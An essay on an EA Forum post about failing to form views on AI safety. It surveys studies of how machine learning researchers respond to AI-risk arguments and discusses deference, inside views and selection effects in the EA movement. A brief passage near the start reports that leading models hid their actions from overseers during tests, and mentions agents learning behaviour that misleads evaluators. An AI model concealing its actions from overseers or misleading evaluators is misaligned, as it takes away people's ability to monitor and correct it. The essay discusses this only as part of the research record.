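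Ngo also rewrote the passage she had complained about. The old text described an agent learning to deceive its evaluator. The new text described the agent learning behaviour that misled the evaluator, and Ngo added that deliberate deception was probably beyond the agents of the time. By 2025, researchers had found cases in which leading models hid their actions from their overseers during tests, sometimes after writing out the intention in their reasoning. Her distinction between misleading behaviour and deliberate deception is more useful now that there are examples of both.

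If bad explanation was the obstacle, good explanation should change minds. Hyvärinen tested this on a small scale by using the course's chat to contact people who seemed to have worked in machine learning before they came to AI safety. Three of those who replied had done so, and all three named *Superintelligence* as a deep influence, which astonished her. But everyone in the chat had liked the subject enough to enrol, so she could not find readers like one of her friends there. He does research on algorithms and had read the same two books. He found Bostrom's "a bit nuts" and Russell "clearly not a madman", and decided to stay out of the subject.

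For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 people in EA who thought either that AGI could not plausibly cause human extinction or that the movement overrated AI safety. About 60% of them had spent 50 hours or less on the subject, and only a quarter worked mainly with AI. Several of their complaints resemble Hyvärinen's. One interviewee said that everything about AI safety seemed to be presented through analogies, and asked for technical detail instead of short stories. Another suspected motivated reasoning among people convinced of the risk, since they gain status from working on such an important problem.

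Trötzmüller concluded that there was demand for better communication, and he thought some interviewees were repeating objections already refuted elsewhere. He did not test whether hearing the refutations would have changed their views. He deliberately recruited sceptics, did not count how often each argument came up, and warned that the sample was not representative. The interviews also took place in the months before ChatGPT was released. One interviewee's example of something a computer would never manage was giving a reasonable answer to the question of when AGI will arrive.

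In December 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns published a pilot study that came closer to the question. They gave eight introductory readings and talks to about 28 researchers, chosen at random from those with papers at three major machine learning conferences. The researchers rated each item from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces written for people like themselves. A series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ranked first, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last. In comments, they complained about philosophical approaches and speculation, and asked for empirical evidence.

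That fits Hyvärinen's preference for Russell over Bostrom. But Gates and Burns did not ask whether anybody had changed their mind, and readers of the study soon noticed that Steinhardt's top-ranked posts barely mention existential risk, while the two least popular items argue for it most directly. The researchers surveyed may have liked Steinhardt's posts because they could agree with them without accepting anything they found hard to believe. One reader concluded that they objected to the content more than the presentation.

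Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured opinions before and after reading. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and got 111 responses. Each participant rated nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", then read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three texts warned about technology or AI, including an essay by Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article for comparison. Participants found Russell's essay the most plausible. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to say that the texts had any effect.

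The test could easily have missed a modest effect, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and they had spent less than five minutes on it. It is still the only one of these studies that compared warnings with a neutral text, and the best-liked warning did not measurably change minds.

Field nevertheless suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. In his survey, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and those who knew it better were less inclined to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Even this may not be an effect of knowledge, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and the sample included AI safety researchers, who know the terms from their job. The experts also disagreed about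 whether existing machine learning methods could produce AGI. Only 27% thought they could, and the safety researchers were much more inclined to think so than the academics. Hyvärinen knew the vocabulary by 2022 and still doubted that existing methods could produce AGI.

Newcomers to the subject may be easier to persuade. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a one-hour event at Harvard, where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction and Kestin presented counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The audience had chosen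 to attend, one of the speakers ran the survey, and nobody checked whether the change lasted beyond the evening. But the pattern is consistent with what Hyvärinen heard from her friends, that the arguments tend to work early or not at all.

The research supports the claim that machine learning people prefer technical material, but it does not show that such material persuades them. The evidence for conversation is slightly stronger. In early 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers individually, presenting the main arguments and asking for their reactions. Five or six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. This effect was self-reported, the study had no comparison group, and the figure does not show in which direction their beliefs changed.

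Hyvärinen had reached a similar idea from her own experience. The most important next step on her list was to find somebody who would explain what they actually thought, put up with her messy views, and help her notice when she slipped into the compatible manner. Her exchange with Otto Barten in the comments partly provided this and reduced her doubt about data.

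## Whether to defer, keep investigating or hold no view

Hyvärinen had asked for conversation, and *How I failed to form views on AI safety* drew many comments on the forum, most of them warm. One reader opened an account to reply. Another, who had been in EA circles for a long time, admitted that they had also failed to form strong views. In November 2022 the organiser of the community-building contest announced that the post had won first place among 53 entries. The organiser also said they had shifted heavily towards AI safety since thinking of the contest.

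A few later posts link to hers. Two appeared within about two weeks, one urging people to write on the forum and one about models of community building, and the sceptical language technologist's post followed in September. People in EA liked her post, and some recognised themselves in it, but there is little sign that it changed how the movement handles the subject, apart from the passage that Richard Ngo rewrote in his curriculum.

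### Advice to leave the question alone

Geoffrey Irving, who led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, mainly concluded from the post that Hyvärinen should ideally work on something other than AGI safety. He said there were plenty of other important things she could do without first settling whether AI risk was real. He also didn't think that indecision disqualified her as an organiser. She could tell members that she had thought about it a fair amount without reaching a satisfactory conclusion, and let them choose whether to look into it. She could add that "a senior AGI safety person" had given her permission to have no view and not be embarrassed about it.

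This is good advice for someone who has spent a year on a question and has other ways to be useful. It didn't come from a lack of concern about AI. Reed (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* that Irving now thinks governments should already be slowing the race towards superintelligence.

Hyvärinen thanked him for the permission and joked that she could use it whenever she needed the opinion of "the EA community", but she was not ready to give up. Irving found that reasonable too. He didn't want her to feel too bad about possibly never having a view, partly because he thought worrying less about it would make any further effort more likely to lead her to the right one. He may well have been right, since so much of her account is about fear of the answer.

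Another commenter disagreed with Irving's advice. The commenter wrote that many people who know machine learning well stay out of safety work because they are unconvinced or have never fully wrestled with the issue, and that Hyvärinen had examined the arguments more rigorously than anyone else the commenter had read. If she continued, she might find unstated assumptions in the field or real flaws, and the field would gain either way. Her complaint about the word "deceive" had already led Ngo to correct his course materials, a small example of this benefit. But most of the benefit goes to the field while the burden falls on Hyvärinen, and Irving was thinking mainly about what would be good for her.

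A third commenter thought Irving was probably right about what was best for Hyvärinen and for the world, but was still a bit sad about it. The commenter remembered an earlier EA in which people argued aggressively about which causes to support, and felt that the movement had drifted towards "live and let live". This is a serious concern, because a movement whose members don't challenge one another's priorities can keep a mistaken one for a long time. Irving answered that Hyvärinen had already put in a lot of time, and that there must be some amount of effort after which nobody should be sad that the arguing has stopped. He offered to have a vicious argument in defence of the claim that such a threshold exists.

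A fourth commenter thought the word "permission" sounded cultish and questioned why anyone would need it from somebody senior to think or feel something. Irving explained that he had meant it as a joke she could use if someone responded to her honest answer by asking "Why aren't you deferring to others?" He agreed that it read badly, and the commenter then saw the joke, though it only works in a community where somebody might really ask that question.

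### Why she kept going

One commenter with an academic background in machine learning asked Hyvärinen why she wanted a personal view if she wasn't considering a career in the field. She answered that AI was the existential risk her training best equipped her to understand, and she was worried that she found the argument so hard to follow. She also found it very annoying not to know why other people in a movement that mattered to all of them were convinced of something. The commenter accepted this, and suspected that the argument was hard to understand because there was no definitive one, only a collection of fuzzy arguments based on intuitions that many people share and she did not.

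Hyvärinen's deeper reason, given in the post itself, is that people who don't know what they are doing can't reliably do good and may do a lot of damage. She describes EA as "a license to care", meaning that she can stop resisting the urge to save the world because careful planning gives her some assurance that her efforts will help. As long as she did not know how important AI safety was, she lacked that assurance, so she would let herself care only about estimating its importance.

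She wondered whether this was just risk aversion. Many people in AI safety say that doing the most good requires taking risks under uncertainty, and she thought this difference in attitude might be the crux she had been looking for. She may be right. People insure their houses without knowing the chance of a fire, and somebody who thinks about AI the same way won't wait for a good estimate before supporting work on it. Waiting can also do harm if the danger is real. But Hyvärinen was deciding what to devote herself to and what to tell a growing group of volunteers, and her caution is easier to defend in those decisions. She started reading in 2021 partly because other people were listening to her "hesitant rambling", and she did not want to drive anyone away from AI safety if it turned out to matter.

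### What an inside view is good for

Whether she needed a view depends on what she would use it for. Nanda, who worked at the AI company Anthropic when he wrote his essay, lists four uses for an inside view and considers some much more important than others.

- Finding the truth: he is mostly unconvinced by this one. It isn't hard to find people who are smarter and have thought about a problem for longer, and averaging several of their opinions will often beat one's own.
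- Helping the community: someone who thinks independently may notice what everybody else has missed. He accepts this but would not give it more than 5% of his effort.
- Motivation: it is very hard to work on something one doesn't believe in. This matters most to him, though he says that people vary.
- Doing good research: a researcher makes many small decisions every day and needs a picture of what is going on in order to make them well.

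He illustrates the last use with ten good safety researchers who all believe different things. An outsider who can't judge between them should give each a 10% chance of being right. But a newcomer who gives a tenth of their time to each research programme will probably make no progress in any of them. It is better to pick one researcher at random and adopt that person's outlook completely, which gives a one in ten chance of real progress on the right programme. The newcomer can then sensibly work every day from a view they think is probably wrong.

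Nanda concludes that people can do useful work without an inside view, for example as engineers, research assistants or operations staff who trust someone else's judgment about what to work on. He compares forming an inside view to doing a PhD, which takes several years, and thinks that whether AGI is an existential risk is a much harder question than most thesis topics. After more than a year of full-time safety research, he was still very confused. For people who mainly do community building, he calls it "totally fine" to have no inside view on hard technical questions like this one.

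Hyvärinen was a community builder with a full-time job elsewhere, so by this standard she was attempting several years' work in her spare time, for a role that didn't require it. Her case supports Irving's advice in that respect. But Nanda values having one's own view mainly for the motivation it gives, and Hyvärinen could not let herself care about AI safety on someone else's word, so a person like her has to form a view or work on something else.

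One reader of Nanda's essay thought he had undervalued how much the community benefits when people form their own views. The reader wrote that the arguments for the long-term importance of AGI safety had been pretty underdeveloped about two years earlier, and were now much better because many more people had published their own views. If so, one more independent thinker's contribution is easy to underrate, because it shows up in other people's arguments.

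Hyvärinen tended to treat having a view as all or nothing. *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (Buck Shlegeris, 2020) describes a middle way. Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, was first convinced by a short argument that superintelligence would be a big deal and nobody knew how to pick a good goal for one, so it might be valuable to work that out. Ten years later he still agreed with the conclusion, but he had realized that he had mistaken a proof sketch for a proof. The argument took a good deal for granted, including that no other upheaval would come first and that people could do useful technical work before knowing what kind of system AGI would be.

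Shlegeris takes his remedy from proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs. In one of these, Lean, a user can write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't yet proved. The program then treats that step as proved and checks the rest. Shlegeris wants people to know where the "sorrys" are in their own beliefs. Someone who writes "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so" next to a step can keep believing it, but now knows what sort of news should change their mind.

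Judged by this method, Hyvärinen had got much further than she thought. She could explain why intelligence doesn't bring good values with it, and she accepted from experience that alignment is hard. The largest gap in her argument was whether anyone will build AGI at all, and she identified it herself when she gave it a 1% chance. Shlegeris also would not have expected her to reach a conclusion on the main question every time she changed her mind about a smaller one.

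He warned against two unhealthy cultures, one where people are too embarrassed to admit that they don't follow an argument for a standard belief, and one where people look down on anyone who believes something because a trusted person does. Hyvärinen experienced some of both, since she hid her confusion in the course and felt she ought to be able to defend a position of her own. Shlegeris, like the commenter who missed the old combativeness, had the impression that EA had come to disapprove of public argument about causes, but he acknowledged that he might just have become more cautious.

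### Counting the same opinion twice

Two of the people who replied to Hyvärinen said they relied on other people's judgment. The commenter who had put the risk at about 10% made decisions as though it were higher, because many intelligent people they respected thought AI safety was more important. The commenter who had almost immediately accepted *Superintelligence* took roughly a weighted average of the views of respected people in EA, and called this intuitive but "kind of bad".

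Either policy is fine if the respected people reached their opinions separately, but that condition was not met in Hyvärinen's own group. The member who took AI risk less seriously in 2021 because of Hyvärinen knew that an equally knowledgeable mutual friend thought it was "super important". This member did not want to study machine learning to find out which of them was right. But Hyvärinen had not reached a conclusion, and at the time she had read very little and was avoiding the question.

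Suppose a newcomer then joins the group, thinking the risk is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The newcomer hears that two thoughtful members are sceptical and halves the odds for each, which gives 1 to 36, or just under 3%. But the second member's doubt was a copy of Hyvärinen's, and hers was not yet a judgment about the arguments. Since the group contains no independent sceptical judgment, the newcomer should have stayed close to 10%.

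The same mistake can happen in the other direction. If the two members had seemed convinced, but one had copied a friend who was repeating what everyone said, the newcomer would have doubled the odds twice and arrived at 4 to 9, about 31%, with just as little reason. Nanda calls this pattern an information cascade. In his example, he works on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob has doubts about Alice, but he sees that two people now agree and works on it even harder. Charlie then sees three people who agree. To guard against this, Nanda separates what he believes from his own reasoning from what he believes after taking other people's views into account, and makes clear which one he is giving.

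Hyvärinen's post does something similar for one person. Anyone who had counted her as an expert sceptic could now read what her scepticism consisted of. One software engineer, who had been trying to learn what people with machine learning expertise think about AI safety, found the post very helpful. It was better evidence than her 2021 remarks, because by then she had read the main arguments and remained unconvinced. But it was still evidence from only one person, and she had said plainly that she had no settled opinion.

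Deferring would not have been easy for her either, because the people she respected disagreed. Her professors thought the real dangers lay elsewhere, while many of her friends in EA thought AI might end humanity. To choose between them, she would have had to decide whether people who teach and build AI systems judge the risk better than people who think about the future of AI, and that takes some understanding of the risk. Another EA writer, worn out by the same problem, half-jokingly considered rolling a die to choose a forecaster. The writer eventually decided that endless reasoning about whom to trust was a way of never forming a view while feeling intellectually serious, and that it would be better to learn the subject.

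### Who stays and who leaves

Even if everyone in EA had thought about AI independently, their agreement could be misleading, because people choose whether to join and whether to stay. Suppose 100 people join, and 50 of them find AI risk plausible. If 90% of those 50 stay but only 30% of the others do, 45 believers and 15 doubters remain. The share of believers has risen from 50% to 75%, although nobody has changed their mind or learned anything. These figures are invented, but the share rises whenever believers are more likely than doubters to stay.

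Hyvärinen writes that if she had known in her first years how many leading figures in EA took AI risk seriously, she might have "hastily concluded" that EA was not for her. She could have ended up liking the movement's advice on charities and finding the rest too strange. One commenter knew people with a strong desire to do good who had been put off this way, and feared that EA was selecting for people who intuitively agree with certain answers.

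A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety made the fullest version of the argument, in an essay on being uneasy about very high estimates of AI risk. The forecaster wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AGI is dangerous, and that no community had put the same effort into arguments against. People who hear the case and think it is nonsense don't usually become full-time critics. A colleague compared this to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full-time defending Christianity than attacking it, so even a fair-minded reader who compares the published arguments may find the defence better prepared. The colleague added that this doesn't show that the better-prepared side is wrong, since defenders of evolution have also collected answers to every creationist objection.

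The forecaster noticed a related problem in how people get persuaded. Some advocates had remarked that each newcomer rejects the case for different reasons, and that they could win people over by talking to them one at a time. A prepared advocate then faces one amateur objection after another, and nobody weighs all the objections together against the whole case. The forecaster still put the chance of catastrophe at around 10%, and aimed the essay at people who put it at 80%.

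One person who replied agreed that critics had put in shallower work, but didn't think this mattered very much. They argued that people in EA look for flaws in their own arguments more than apologists do. In their view, the field is fairly old, and a ten-to-one imbalance is serious when people are looking for the tenth argument but much less so by the thousandth, when few important considerations can still be missing. A reader who suspects bias in the community can also examine the arguments directly.

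This is a good answer for someone who can examine the arguments. It is less useful to people who defer because they can't, and the selection argument concerns them most. It also deals with missing arguments better than with unusual intuitions. Hyvärinen knew the arguments. She and Otto Barten disagreed mainly about how likely anyone is to build AGI within a century, and both relied largely on intuition. If people with her intuition tend to leave, examining arguments will not show how common that intuition is among those who understand the subject.

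Ngo had made a related point under Shlegeris's post in 2020. Shlegeris had written that people generally have better opinions the longer they have been in EA. Ngo replied that this fails wherever EA is systematically wrong. If AI risk is not a big deal, for example, time spent in EA makes people's opinions on it worse, and members won't notice because they share the mistake. He also thought it odd to discuss deference only as deference to other people in EA.

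But few outsiders have thought about the question for long. In the comments on *large epistemological concerns i should maybe have about ea*, one person suggested that EA and its neighbours are the best-informed group on existential risk from AI more or less "by default", with all the biases that come with that. Another answered that people in cryptocurrency have thought far more about cryptocurrency than most, and that this is no reason to take their word for its value. An employee of 80,000 Hours described listening to people who know a lot about AI and give high estimates, then lowering the result to account for possible bias, which left the employee near 5%. It is hard to decide how much to lower the estimates, though, and the employee noticed that doing so gives the people who make them a reason to exaggerate.

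A group's record of predictions is a better check, because selection alone doesn't make forecasts come true. Dylan Matthews (2026) argues from such a record in *the ai people have been right a lot*. He went to an EA conference as a journalist in 2015, found it dominated by talk of AI, and worried in an article that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from the world's poorest people. He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists would be putting out joint statements about the dangers, and financial institutions and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks he was plainly wrong and those institutions were worse at prediction than he had supposed. He trusts the people who expected transformative AI "much, much more". His examples include two forecasters from those circles whose predictions for 2025 were very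 accurate, except that they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn.

Matthews now works for a large funder with roots in EA, and the people he remembers from 2015 are partly those who turned out to be right. Even so, the movement's record of predicting AI's progress is hard to dismiss. One commenter who had thought AI was "a nothingburger" said being wrong about its trajectory was already a huge update. Another still doubted that the movement had done anything to reduce the danger, but that is a separate question from how well it predicted AI's progress.

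Nanda suggests asking how much feedback experts get from the world, and whether they would know if they were wrong. By this test, people in AI safety deserve more trust on how fast AI improves than on whether it will destroy humanity, because they can check their forecasts of progress every year. Progress was also where Hyvärinen was most sceptical. Someone in her position could therefore defer a good deal on her 1% estimate about progress, and much less on her 80% estimate about what a superintelligence would do. Her post describes in unusual detail what it is like not to know when to trust other people, and on which questions, but it doesn't give a rule for deciding.
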